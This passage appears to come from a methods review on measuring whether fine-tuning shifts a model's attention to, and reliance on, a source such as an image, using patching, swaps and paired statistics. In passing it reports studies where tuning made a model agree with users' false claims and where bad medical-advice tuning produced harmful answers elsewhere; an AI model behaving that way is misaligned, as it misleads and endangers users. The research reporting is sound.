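| Method | Rank correlation with measured effects | Fall in log-probability after blocking top five regions |
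|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Fitted attention | 0.72 | 1.00 |

Random scores had a surprisingly high correlation of 0.31, possibly because blocking more regions does more damage, whichever regions they are. On this measure, average attention was only slightly better than chance.

Researchers could use coefficients fitted on a base model to interpret attention in the tuned model only if training left the value vectors and later layers unchanged, because the fit assumes that a given amount of attention in a head always has the same effect. In the earlier example, a token had a weight of 0.2 and a value component of 3.0 in the base model, so a perfect fit would give its head a coefficient of 3. In tuned version A, the weight rose to 0.4 and the value component fell to 1.5, so the fit predicts a contribution of 1.2 when the actual contribution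 is 0.6. In version B, the weight stayed at 0.2 and the value component rose to 6.0, so the fit predicts 0.6 when the actual contribution is 1.2.

Kang and colleagues say that each model needs its own fit, mainly because architectures differ. A base model and its tuned version share an architecture, so coefficients may transfer better between them, especially after light fine-tuning. But even within one model, the fit weakened when the task changed. Coefficients learned on mathematics problems had a correlation of 0.72 on other mathematics problems and 0.54 on documents.

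Researchers could easily test whether the base model's coefficients transfer to the tuned model by running a few hundred ablations on the tuned model and checking whether those coefficients predict the effects as well as newly fitted ones do. This would also help settle whether training changes the relation between attention and reliance, which the debate over attention as explanation left open. If the old coefficients still worked, a shift in attention between the two models would be much easier to interpret.

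Even then, the predictions might have the wrong scale. Both methods fit the coefficients by correlation, which stays the same if every effect doubles. If fine-tuning doubled the influence of every part of the input, the old coefficients could still rank the parts perfectly without reflecting the increase. Fitting the coefficients to the sizes of the effects, for instance by minimising the squared error, would solve this.

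### Comparing scores between two models

The scale of the output also complicates gradients and patching. Ferrando and colleagues point out that adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An attribution score for the single logit of "four" can therefore differ between two models that behave identically. Using the logit difference removes this ambiguity, but fine-tuning can still enlarge that difference by making the model more confident overall.

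Suppose training does nothing except multiply all the logits by two. If "four" and "six" are the only possible answers, replacing a four-hole picture with a less clear one might have these effects:

| Measure | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Logit difference, original picture | 2 | 4 |
| Logit difference, replacement picture | 1 | 2 |
| Fall in logit difference | 1 | 2 |
| Probability of "four", original picture | 0.88 | 0.98 |
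| Probability of "four", replacement picture | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Fall in probability | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Share of logit difference lost | 50% | 50% |

The image's effect doubles if we measure it by the logit difference and shrinks by a third if we measure it by probability. Both models prefer "four" either way. Scores from gradient times input, integrated gradients and attribution patching would double along with the logit difference, for the words of the question as well as for the image. So a rise in the image's score is more convincing evidence that the model uses the image more if the scores of other sources did not rise in proportion.

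Another problem with plain gradients is that they can change even when a head's output doesn't. If training doubled a head's value vectors and halved its output matrix, its output would stay the same, but the gradient with respect to each value vector would halve. Multiplying the gradient by the value vector cancels the change.

Dividing each head's effect by the model's total effect, as Li and colleagues do, makes heads easier to compare between models. If a head accounts for 30% of the picture's effect in the base model and 60% in the tuned model, a uniform change in confidence can't explain the difference. But if every head's contribution doubled because the model had come to depend more on the picture, all the shares would stay the same. Detecting that increase requires measuring the total effect by changing the picture itself.

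Shares are also unreliable when the total effect is small, as it is likely to be in a base model that makes little use of the image. By Li and colleagues' bound, the error in a share can be as large as $\varepsilon / |\Delta|$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the error can reach 5 percentage points if the image shifts the logit difference by 2, and 50 points if it shifts it by 0.2.

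## Did the attention shift itself cause the change in behaviour?

Suppose that after fine-tuning, a model attends more to the image and also counts holes better. The extra attention may have caused the improvement, but some other change may have caused both. For example, earlier layers may have learned to produce clearer vectors for the image patches. The keys computed from these vectors would match the queries better, which would raise attention, and the values computed from them would improve the count even if attention stayed the same.

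In other words, attention is a possible mediator, a variable through which training affects behaviour. Researchers can test for mediation by swapping attention patterns between the two models, where a pattern is the full set of attention weights for a given input:

1. Give the base model the tuned model's pattern. If the attention shift is enough to produce the new behaviour, the behaviour should appear.
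2. Give the tuned model the base model's pattern. If the tuned model needs the shift, the behaviour should disappear.

Both models have to process identical text. The swap also has to cover every layer, because a change in one layer's output would otherwise alter the attention weights in the next. If $Y(A, M)$ is a measure of behaviour when model $M$ runs with attention pattern $A$, the two tests measure

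$$Y(A_{\text{tuned}}, \text{base}) - Y(A_{\text{base}}, \text{base}) \quad \text{and} \quad Y(A_{\text{tuned}}, \text{tuned}) - Y(A_{\text{base}}, \text{tuned})$$

These can differ. Take the earlier example of a single token with a weight of 0.2 and a value component of 3.0 in the base model, and add a version C in which both quantities double:

| Tuned model | Weight | Value component | Total change in contribution | Gain when the base model gets the tuned weight | Loss when the tuned model gets the base weight |
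|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A | 0.4 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Version B | 0.2 | 6.0 | +0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Version C | 0.4 | 6.0 | +1.8 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

In version C, giving the base model the tuned weight produces a third of the increase, while restoring the base weight in the tuned model removes two thirds of it. The fractions differ because extra attention has a larger effect once the value component has doubled. In version A, both tests show an effect of the extra attention even though the total change is zero. A study of mediation therefore needs to run both tests and measure the total change.

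### Moving attention patterns alone

Baherwani and colleagues ran the first test on two checkpoints close together in training and recovered most of a new ability. Two studies of vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, moved attention between networks that differed much more than those checkpoints did.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Attention Transfer for Vision Transformers*, started with a 24-layer teacher network that had learned to reconstruct hidden parts of images. They then trained a student network of the same design, starting from random parameters, to classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection. The student used the teacher's attention weights on every image and learned everything else, including its value vectors.

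| Method | Accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|
| Training from scratch | 83.0% |
| Copying the pre-trained teacher's attention | 85.1% |
| Copying the attention of the teacher after fine-tuning | 85.6% |
| Training the student to imitate the pre-trained teacher's attention | 85.7% |
| Fine-tuning all the teacher's parameters | 85.7% |

Copying the teacher's attention gave the student 2.1 of the 2.7 points gained from pre-training. Combining the predictions of an imitating student and a fine-tuned teacher raised accuracy to 86.3%, so the student had not simply reproduced the teacher. The table also includes a small comparison of attention from before and after fine-tuning, in which the student scored half a point higher with the fine-tuned teacher's attention.

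However, the student trained with the teacher's attention in place, so the rest of the network could adapt to it. A base model in a mediation test isn't trained with the attention pattern it is given, so it can't adapt in this way. The experiment shows what a network can learn to do with an attention pattern, which may be far more than a model can do with the pattern without that training.

Even with training, a transferred attention pattern does not always help. In *Attention Transfer Is Not Universally Effective for Vision Transformers*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with 20 teachers from 11 families. Attention transfer beat training from scratch by up to 13.9 points in seven families, but made the student worse by up to 5.1 points in the other four. The failures persisted with longer training and on other datasets.

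The students could imitate these teachers' attention but could not use it well. Qin and colleagues traced the problem to differences in design. For instance, some of the teachers rescaled each layer's output with learned factors, and the standard student did not. When the researchers gave the student the components it lacked, without the teacher's trained values, transfer succeeded in all four families. The same components did not help a student trained from scratch.

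The result shows that the usefulness of an attention pattern varies with the network that uses it. A base model and its tuned version have the same architecture, so this particular mismatch would not arise between them, but training that changes value vectors could create a milder one. The base model might then not benefit from a pattern that the tuned model depends on.

### Adding attention to an untrained model

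In their study of reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of attention by adding a fixed bias $\lambda$ to the match scores of all image tokens in the later half of the base model's language layers. They did not transfer the trained model's attention pattern. The bias raised accuracy by 5.00 percentage points on counting holes in FrozenLake, 1.11 on reading a blurred card in EzPoints, 2.86 on counting boxes in the puzzle game Sokoban, and 1.75 on naming the object straight ahead in Navigation, a simulated house.

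The researchers reserved a fifth of each set of images for testing, which comes to 180 questions for FrozenLake and EzPoints and 140 for Sokoban. The Navigation percentages fit 800 answers rather than the expected 160, so that score may cover the whole set. Converted into correct answers, the results are:

| Task | Answers scored | No bias | Bias on image tokens | Bias on text tokens | Bias on all prompt tokens |
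|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 180 | 52 | 61 | 42 | 55 |
| EzPoints | 180 | 148 | 150 | 140 | 147 |
| Sokoban | 140 | 35 | 39 | 34 | 37 |
| Navigation | 800 | 630 | 644 | 630 | 631 |

The image bias therefore produced a net gain of nine correct answers in FrozenLake, two in EzPoints and four in Sokoban. The paper does not report how many answers changed in each direction. The gain in FrozenLake would be convincing if only those nine answers had changed, but if the bias had corrected 15 answers and made six correct ones wrong, a net change at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

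The last column gives a rough idea of the noise. Adding the same number to every match score leaves the softmax unchanged, so a bias on all prompt tokens should have almost no effect until the model has generated some text. On FrozenLake, where the model is asked for only a number, this bias still added three correct answers.

Although the samples are small, more attention to the image probably helps the base model. Biasing attention towards text instead reduced the number of correct answers by ten in FrozenLake and eight in EzPoints. When the researchers learned the strength of the bias from training questions, accuracy rose in all nine combinations of three other models and three tasks. The image sets also contain equal numbers of pictures for each answer, so a model could not gain much by repeating the same answer.

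Whether extra attention explains the gains from reinforcement learning is less clear. Zhang and colleagues chose the bias for its effect on accuracy, by cross-validation over nine values from 0 to 5. A mediation test would instead use the shift that training produced, which in FrozenLake was from about 24.5% to 25.8% of the attention. For a head that gives the image a share $m$ of its attention, the bias changes this share to

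$$m' = \frac{m e^{\lambda}}{m e^{\lambda} + 1 - m}$$

If every head gave the image the average share of its attention, a bias of about 0.07 would reproduce the shift from training. The smallest non-zero bias the researchers tried was 0.25, which would raise the share by 4.9 points to 29.4%, compared with a rise of 1.3 points from training. Applying the bias to only half of the layers would roughly halve the average rise, but it would still be larger than the one from training. These estimates are rough, because heads that give the image almost all or almost none of their attention would shift less.

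The paper does not state the chosen bias or how far it moved attention. In Sokoban, the learned bias raised the image's relative attention per token (RAPT) from 0.411 to 0.632. Together with the figures for text, this implies that the image's share of attention rose from about 17% to 26%. This shift is about seven times as large as the one reinforcement learning produced in FrozenLake.

The fixed bias also helped models already trained with reinforcement learning. On FrozenLake, it added 3.9 to 7.8 points at different stages of training, about as much as it added to the base model. If training had worked mainly by supplying attention that the base model lacked, the bias should have added less after training. Training may have shifted attention too little to use up that benefit, but then the shift would probably explain only a small part of the improvement. This argument would fail if the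 small average shift came from large changes in the few heads that matter.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their results support attention reallocation as "a contributing mechanism" in the gain. They do not report a reverse experiment, which would test even this limited claim directly. Restoring the base model's attention in the trained model would show whether the trained model's better counting depends on the shift. A cruder test would use a negative bias to bring the image's share of attention back to 24.5%.

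### Moving and freezing layers

A second study of reinforcement learning found that attention to the image rose in every model, while a measure of dependence on the image did not. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) compared vision-language models from three training projects, each of which had taken a Qwen model through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. In all three, reinforcement learning raised attention from the reasoning tokens to the image in the middle and late layers, with little change in the early ones.

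The researchers measured how much a model depended on the image by the share of questions it answered correctly with the picture but incorrectly when a black image replaced it. A second score counted the mathematics questions that the model answered correctly both from the picture and from a written description of it.

| Project | Image-dependence score, before and after reinforcement learning | Picture-and-description score, before and after |
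|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 |
| Revisual | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 |

Attention rose in all three projects, but the image-dependence score fell in two of them. This is weak evidence against treating the attention shift as a sign of greater reliance on the image, because the score can also fall when a model gets better at guessing without the image. The tests may also have been small, since all the scores are whole percentages, as they would be if each test had only 100 questions.

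Li, Li and Zhou then built hybrid models. They divided the 28 language layers into early, middle and late groups and replaced some groups in the supervised model with the corresponding layers from the model after reinforcement learning. Replacing the middle and late layers raised the picture-and-description score by 4, 5 and 3 points in the three projects, and the text-only mathematics score by 3, 1 and 4. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning consistently refines the middle and late layers.

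But other hybrids did about as well. New early and middle layers raised the picture-and-description score by 8, 4 and 2 points. In MMR1, new early layers alone raised the mathematics score from 60 to 79, although the model with reinforcement learning applied throughout scored only 62. A hybrid that scores far above both of the models it combines suggests that the scores are noisy or that layers interact in ways that make it hard to attribute the gain to one group.

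In a final experiment, the researchers repeated reinforcement learning for OpenMMReasoner while keeping one group of layers fixed:

| Training | Image dependence | Picture and description | Text-only mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| Full reinforcement learning | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| Early layers frozen | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Middle layers frozen | 25 | 29 | 38 |
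| Late layers frozen | 30 | 27 | 34 |

Most of the improvement did not require any change to the late layers. With those layers frozen, training still produced six of the eight points gained in the picture-and-description score and all eight points gained in mathematics. These figures do not support their claim that freezing the late layers "eliminates improvements".

Both experiments change whole layers, including the feedforward networks and the value and output matrices, so neither isolates attention. Measuring attention in the model with frozen late layers would show whether its late attention to the image still rose. If it did not, most of the improvement occurred without the late part of the shift. If it did, changes in earlier layers must have caused the rise.

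### Patching between a base model and its tuned version

Activation patching can also move a smaller part of the computation from one model to the other. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) introduced cross-model activation patching, which runs the base and tuned models on the same input. Copying a head's output from the tuned model into the base model tests whether that output improves the base model's answer. This can work because the tuned model started from the base model's parameters, so the two still represent information in similar ways.

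Llama-7B read sentences such as "The apple is in box F, the computer is in Box Q" and then had to say what a given box contained. It answered correctly 66% of the time, and it matched this accuracy when the researchers replaced the outputs of all but 72 of its attention heads with averages. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic reached 82%. With only the same 72 heads intact, these versions scored 73% and 72%, so fine-tuning had kept the original mechanism and added to it.

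In this mechanism, some heads compute the position of the correct object and pass it to the queries of later heads, which attend to that position and copy the object into the answer. Patching parts of the mechanism from the tuned models into Llama-7B improved its performance. Prakash and colleagues attribute most of the gain from fine-tuning to better handling of the positional information, which helps the later heads find the correct object.

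Attention seems to be one step in a causal chain. Training improved the information that enters the queries, the queries directed attention to the right place, and the heads then copied the object. Copying a head's output cannot test the attention step alone, because the output depends on both the attention weights and the values they multiply. That test would require copying only the attention weights into the base model and keeping the base model's values.

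### Whether a late change depends on earlier ones

A change in late attention may be useful only after the tuned model's earlier layers have done their work. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, developed a test for this kind of dependence. It splits both models at the same layer and runs all four combinations of early and late parts. If $U$ is the state that the early layers produce and $L$ is the set of late layers, the outcome is

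$$Y(U, L) = \mathrm{logit}(t^{+}) - \mathrm{logit}(t^{-})$$

When comparing released models, Zhou let both continue the same prompt until their preferred next tokens differed. Here $t^{+}$ is the tuned model's choice at that point and $t^{-}$ is the base model's. The effect of the tuned late layers after each kind of early state is

$$\Delta_{\text{base}} = Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{tuned}}) - Y(U_{\text{base}}, L_{\text{base}})$$

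$$\Delta_{\text{tuned}} = Y(U_{\text{tuned}}, L_{\text{tuned}}) - Y(U_{\text{tuned}}, L_{\text{base}})$$

and their difference is the interaction, $C = \Delta_{\text{tuned}} - \Delta_{\text{base}}$. An interaction near zero means that the late change works equally well after either model's early layers. A positive one means that it works better after the tuned model's own.

| Tuned model | $\Delta_{\text{base}}$ | $\Delta_{\text{tuned}}$ | $C$ |
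|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMath2, on mathematics prompts | 3.430 | 3.275 | −0.154 |
| Average of five instruction-tuned models | 0.759 | 2.439 | 1.680 |

In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on mathematics, the late layers favoured the model's own next token by over three logits even when the base model supplied the early state. In the instruction-tuned models, about two thirds of the late layers' effect depended on changes in earlier layers. Someone who studied only the tuned models would find large late effects in both cases and miss this difference.

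Released models differ in many ways, so Zhou also ran a controlled experiment. He trained Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to give answers in one of four formats, such as plain text or JSON. The prompts requested the format in ordinary words in one version of the training data and with made-up codes such as "DAX" in the other. The target answers and training settings were the same for both versions.

Training with the codes instead of ordinary words raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen (95% confidence interval 3.07 to 9.47) and 4.18 in Llama (2.11 to 6.70). The interaction was higher with codes for all three random seeds in both models. Presumably the early layers had to learn what each code meant before the late layers could act on it. However, the interaction was still negative in two of the three Llama runs with codes, so training with new codes does not always make the late layers work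 better with the tuned early layers than with the base ones.

The same four combinations would work for testing attention, with the attention pattern in place of the late layers and the rest of the model in place of the early state. In version C above, the extra weight adds 0.6 in the base model and 1.2 in the tuned one. The interaction is the difference, 0.6, which is the part of the change that neither the new weight nor the new value would produce alone.

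In the five instruction-tuned models Zhou tested, the tuned late layers made the tuned model's token the top choice in 22.3% of cases when given the base model's state and in 51.3% when given the tuned model's state. Zhou measured only single tokens, at points chosen because the models disagreed, so these figures do not describe whole answers.

### Behaviour in the stored keys and values

In *KV-Cache Patching*, Loos and Eberle (2026) moved the keys and values of earlier tokens between the base model and the tuned model. A language model stores these vectors in its KV cache to avoid recomputing them for each new token. When the base model generates an answer from the tuned model's cache, it uses its own parameters but attends to a prompt that the tuned model processed. Giving the tuned model the base model's cache tests whether the tuned model needs its own.

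They fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks each. The base model mostly adopted habits of style, such as always answering in German, when given the tuned model's cache, and the tuned model largely lost them when given the base model's cache. The same was often true of broader tendencies, such as agreeing with a user's false claims. Skills such as converting a request into a formal structure mostly did not transfer to the base model, and the tuned model generally kept them when given the base model's cache for the prompt.

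The effect was concentrated at a few tokens. For several behaviours in Qwen2.5-7B, the base model's predictions moved sharply towards the tuned model's as soon as the swap covered the system prompt, and moved again at the formatting tokens just before the answer. Fine-tuning seems to have stored some behaviours at these tokens, which were the same in every training example.

Swapping the whole cache replaces keys and values together, so it cannot show whether attention caused the change. Loos and Eberle cite work by Lin and colleagues, who had instruction-tuned models reuse their base model's cache and found that the reused values affected safety more than the reused keys. This suggests that, at least in that setting, the content in the values mattered more than the keys' effect on attention. Even swapping only the keys would not transfer the full attention pattern, because the receiving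 model still computes its own queries.

The results also depended on the strength of the training. When Qwen2.5-7B was trained to answer in German at the standard learning rate, it stopped doing so if it was given the base model's cache for the prompt. At a learning rate 20 times higher, 86% of its answers were still in German with the same swap. Throughout this range of learning rates, giving the base model the tuned model's cache made it answer in German in most cases. So the two directions of a swap can give different results because stronger training gave the model more than one way to produce the same behaviour.

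### Base states and tuned parameters

Sharma and Trivedi (2026), in *Representational Inertia*, replaced more of the computation, using a method they call activation stitching. At a given layer, they overwrote the tuned model's vectors for all tokens with the base model's, then let the tuned model's remaining layers finish the answer. Zhou's test also combined a base early state with tuned late layers, but Sharma and Trivedi repeated this at different layers and for whole answers.

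Inserting the original model's state partway through the fine-tuned model often restored the original behaviour, even when many tuned layers were still to come. This held across several kinds of behaviour. For example, a version of Qwen2.5-14B fine-tuned on bad medical advice also gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, at a rate of 35.6%. Inserting the original model's state at layer 20 of 48 lowered this to 5.0%. Its medical advice then scored 58.3 out of 100, compared with 81.9 for the original model, so some of the effect of fine-tuning on medical advice remained.

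Sharma and Trivedi warn against concluding from this swap alone that fine-tuning installed the behaviour in the layers before it. The later layers may also have changed but be unable to overcome the base model's state. Locating the behaviour in the early layers also requires inserting the tuned state into the base model and finding that the behaviour appears. When they tried both directions, some behaviours needed many more tuned layers to appear than to disappear.

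A similar problem arises with individual heads. Even if a head attends more to the image after fine-tuning, and copying its output into the base model restores the new behaviour, the head's own parameters may be unchanged, because earlier layers could have altered its queries and values. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore copied a component's trained parameters, rather than its activations, into the base model and measured how far this restored an internal direction associated with following instructions.

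Sun and colleagues found likely sources of the change in early layers, while heads in the middle layers mainly gathered and passed on what those sources produced. A head can therefore be important to a new behaviour even if training made the change elsewhere. Their method traces a change to its source in the parameters. For attention heads, however, they copied the query and output matrices together, which alters both where a head attends and how it writes its result, so their method, like the others, does not isolate the attention pattern.

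### From location to reliance

Even when a change is located precisely, it may not be a change in how much the model relies on a source. In the German example, the tuned behaviour moved with the cached vectors for formatting tokens that are identical in every prompt. Even if attention to those tokens mattered a great deal, the model would not be relying more on anything the user had written. Similarly, the late layers of OpenMath2 strongly favoured the tuned model's next token, but that could reflect either better use of the numbers in the problem or a general tendency to write solutions in a certain way.

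To test a claim about reliance, a swap of attention patterns should measure how much changing the source changes the output. In the earlier example, replacing a four-hole picture with a six-hole one lowers the probability of "four" by 0.10 in the base model and by 0.25 in the tuned model. If the fall is 0.12 when the base model uses the tuned model's attention patterns for both pictures, those patterns alone reproduce only 0.02 of the 0.15 increase in reliance. If the fall is 0.23 when the tuned model uses the base model's patterns, taking away the tuned patterns removes only 0.02 of the increase. Attention to the image and reliance on it would both have risen, but the rise in attention would explain little of the rise in reliance.

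## What experiment would show that fine-tuning increased reliance on a source?

Before asking what caused a rise in reliance, we need to show that reliance rose. This takes four measurements, because the base model and the tuned model must each answer the same questions with the original source and with a replacement.

### The basic design

Suppose a team has fine-tuned a vision-language model and wants to know whether it now relies more on the picture. The experiment has six steps:

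1. Name the source and its replacement, for example a picture and a similar picture with a different correct answer.
2. Choose the measure of output and the scale for comparing effects.
3. Fix a set of test items that neither model has trained on.
4. Fix the text. Both models receive the same prompt. Letting each model write its own reasoning measures reliance in ordinary use, including whatever reaches the answer through that reasoning. Giving both the same written reasoning measures only what the picture adds to it.
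5. Run both models on every item, once with the original picture and once with the same replacement.
6. Subtract the base model's effect from the tuned model's effect.

With accuracy as the measure, the last step gives

$$\Delta R = (p_{\text{tuned}} - p'_{\text{tuned}}) - (p_{\text{base}} - p'_{\text{base}})$$

where $p$ is accuracy with the original picture and $p'$ is accuracy with the replacement, scored against the original picture's answer. Statisticians call this a difference-in-differences.

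A replacement can affect the answer for reasons unrelated to its content, such as covering part of the picture. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) therefore subtracts the error under a matched control edit. To test reliance on text inside an image, the researchers pasted in a sentence denying that an object was present and compared the result with that of pasting in a sentence correctly saying it was there. In two models, placebo edits moved the answers about a tenth as much as erasing the object did.

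Here are a base model and two possible tuned models, each tested on 500 items:

| Model | Accuracy with the source | Accuracy with the replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| Tuned, version D | 75% | 58% | 17 points |
| Tuned, version E | 75% | 40% | 35 points |

The two tuned models are equally accurate with the source. Version D's effect is 2 points larger than the base model's, and version E's is 20 points larger. If we treat the four accuracies in each comparison as independent, the standard error of the difference is

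$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{4} p_k(1-p_k)}$$

which comes to about 4.3 points in both cases. For version D, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −6 to +10 points. The result is no evidence that reliance rose, and no evidence that it stayed the same either, since it is compatible with an increase of 10 points. For version E the interval is about 12 to 28 points, which is good evidence that this model relies more on the picture than the base model does, at least on items like these.

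### Pairing by item

The four accuracies are not really independent, because they come from the same items, and an easy item tends to be easy in all four runs. A better analysis computes the difference-in-differences for each item and then averages. If $y_i$ is 1 when a model answers item $i$ correctly and 0 otherwise,

$$d_i = (y_{i,\text{tuned}} - y'_{i,\text{tuned}}) - (y_{i,\text{base}} - y'_{i,\text{base}})$$

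and the standard error is the standard deviation of $d_i$ divided by $\sqrt{N}$. Suppose that for version D, $d_i$ is +1 on 55 items, −1 on 45 and 0 on the other 400. The average is still 2 points, but the interval shrinks to about −2 to +6. That still includes zero, though it now rules out a large increase. To narrow the interval to 2 points on either side, the team would need about 1,900 items with this pairing, compared with about 8,800 if it treated the accuracies as independent.

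*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls pairing a "free" reduction in variance and recommends that technical reports include paired differences and their standard errors. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of noise that remain after pairing. Data noise comes from testing on one sample of questions rather than another. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and averaging over several answers reduces it. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, an unpaired test needs a gap of about 11 points to detect a difference between two typical models with accuracies near 50%. Pairing and averaging reduce the required gap to 2 to 4 points.

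### An example with three models

The result also depends on which model is the baseline. In *Attention-guided Fine-tuning of Multimodal Large Language Models Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Sinha, Xiong and colleagues (2026) trained six vision-language models to write out their reasoning, once with ordinary supervised fine-tuning and once with two additional objectives. One rewarded attention to the image during the reasoning, and the other discouraged the model from settling on an answer early.

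The experiment measured dependence on the image by replacing it with a blank one, keeping the reference reasoning fixed, and recording how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. It covered three benchmarks, for a total of 18 combinations of model and benchmark. In 17 of them, the model trained with the additional objectives depended more on the image than the ordinarily fine-tuned model did.

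However, ordinary fine-tuning often reduced dependence on the image, as Sinha and colleagues note. It did so in 15 of the 18 combinations. Compared with the original models, the models with the additional objectives depended more on the image in seven cases, less in nine, and equally in two. Some of the scores were:

| Model and benchmark | Original model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With additional objectives |
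|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, CV-Bench | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.48 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ChartQA | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Gemma-12B, CLEVR | 0.58 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
| Gemma-12B, CV-Bench | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.49 |

The new objectives seem to have prevented part of the loss in reliance, and only sometimes to have raised reliance above its original level. In the last row, attention moved as the researchers intended. The ratio of image attention during the answer to image attention during the reasoning fell from 0.252 in the original model to 0.135. Dependence on the image also fell. The paper reports the original models separately, so this comparison assumes that all three versions answered the same test questions.

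In 500 examples, Sinha and colleagues also hid the part of the picture that the question was about. On CLEVR, confidence in the correct answer fell by 59.85 points after training with the additional objectives and by 28.05 points after ordinary fine-tuning. This is strong evidence of a difference between the two kinds of training, but the test didn't include the original models, so it cannot show whether either kind increased reliance.

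### The choice of scale

Suppose another tuned model, version F, scores 95% with the source and 82% with the replacement. Whether its reliance is higher or lower than the base model's depends on how we express the effect:

| Scale | Base (60% and 45%) | Version F (95% and 82%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in accuracy | 15 points | 13 points | Down |
| Fall as a share of accuracy with the source | 25% | 14% | Down |
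| Factor by which errors increase | 1.4 | 3.6 | Up |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.61 | 1.43 | Up |

The log-odds of a correct answer are $\log(p/(1-p))$. They stretch the scale near 0% and 100%, where a few percentage points are a large proportional change in errors or successes. With 500 items and four independent accuracies, the interval for the change in the effect is about −9 to +5 points in accuracy and about 0.3 to 1.3 in log-odds. A team could therefore truthfully report either no detectable change using accuracy or a clear increase using log-odds. Larger samples would not resolve this disagreement between the two scales.

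The same problem arises in medical statistics. *Interpretation of interaction* (Berrington de González and Cox, 2007) discusses a study of lung cancer in which smoking multiplied the risk by 21.7, asbestos by 10.2, and both together by 43.1. The combined figure would be 30.9 if the excess risks added and 221.3 if the risks multiplied. The data were consistent with addition, so the two exposures appear to act independently on an additive scale and to weaken each other on a multiplicative one. The paper calls such an interaction removable because a change of scale can make it disappear. A change of scale can't remove an interaction in which an effect reverses direction.

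Version E passes this stricter test. Its accuracy is higher than the base model's with the source (75% against 60%) and lower with the replacement (40% against 45%), so the gap between the two conditions is wider on any scale that preserves the order of the accuracies. In version D, accuracy rose in both conditions. The result for version E holds only if the fall from 45% to 40% is real, and with 500 unpaired items the interval for that change is about −11 to +1 points. The team would need pairing or more items to claim an increase on every scale.

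When no reversal occurs, the team has to choose a scale that fits the claim, and it should do so before seeing the results. Accuracy points are the natural unit for measuring how many more answers would be wrong after someone supplied a false picture. If the claim is about how strongly the picture pushes the model towards an answer, log-odds are more suitable, because they leave room for an effect to grow when accuracy is near its limit. Berrington de González and Cox warn against choosing a scale merely because it simplifies the results, if nobody can interpret effects on it.

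*Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (2026) instead measures image reliance as a normalised fall in performance when the image is withheld. *The Differential Geometry of Homogeneity Spaces Across Effect Scales* (2015) argues on theoretical grounds that differences in probability tend to vary more between groups than ratios or odds ratios do. A change in accuracy points between two models with very different accuracies is therefore less surprising than it looks.

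Whichever scale is used, a report should give all four raw accuracies, so that readers can convert them, and the result on at least one other scale. If the two results conflict, the report must state which scale its claim is based on. For version F, it could say that a false picture lowers accuracy slightly less after tuning than before, but divides the odds of a correct answer by 4.2 after tuning, compared with 1.8 before.

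### Variation between training runs

The intervals above reflect only the choice of test items. They don't include variation between repeated runs of the same training, which might produce models that rely on the picture to different degrees.

Researchers have known that attention varies with the random seed since 2019, when Wiegreffe and Pinter compared eight seeds. That year, in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, Madhyastha and Jain trained text classifiers ten times each, changing only the seed. They compared the 20% of words in each text that received the most attention in each run. On average, 40–60% of these words differed between seeds. Two runs could classify a film review correctly, with high confidence, while attending to completely different words. Gradients and LIME, a method that approximates the model locally with a simpler one, were similarly unstable.

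Those classifiers started from random parameters. Newer evidence suggests that fine-tuning runs also differ a lot, although sharing a base model should reduce the differences. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned models to reason in Greek and repeated one configuration with three seeds. The average scores on their benchmark were 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. This 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or training method they had been trying to interpret. An error bar based only on test items would have been far too narrow, at about ±3.4 points for a benchmark of that size. They calculated that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 seeds per training method, and that detecting a 3.2-point effect would take about 40.

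A noise floor for one measurement does not apply to another. In each of the same three Greek runs, the typical reasoning text was entirely in Greek, whereas none of 1,000 reasoning texts from the base models were in Greek, so that effect is clear without elaborate statistics. A team studying reliance should therefore measure how much the difference-in-differences varies between seeds. It may vary less than accuracy, if a bad run lowers accuracy by similar amounts with the source and with the replacement.

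Measurements inside the model also vary between training runs that differ only in seed. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, broke the internal vectors of Qwen3-1.7B into many separate features and recorded which features in layer 14 tended to be active together with which features in layer 22. They kept the 10,000 strongest links and measured the distance between two models as one minus the share of their combined links that both had. The distance was 0.057–0.061 between the base model and a fine-tuned one, and 0.034–0.038 between two fine-tuned models that differed only in seed. The distance between seeds was more than half the distance from the base model, so a single before-and-after comparison would attribute to fine-tuning some changes that depend on the seed.

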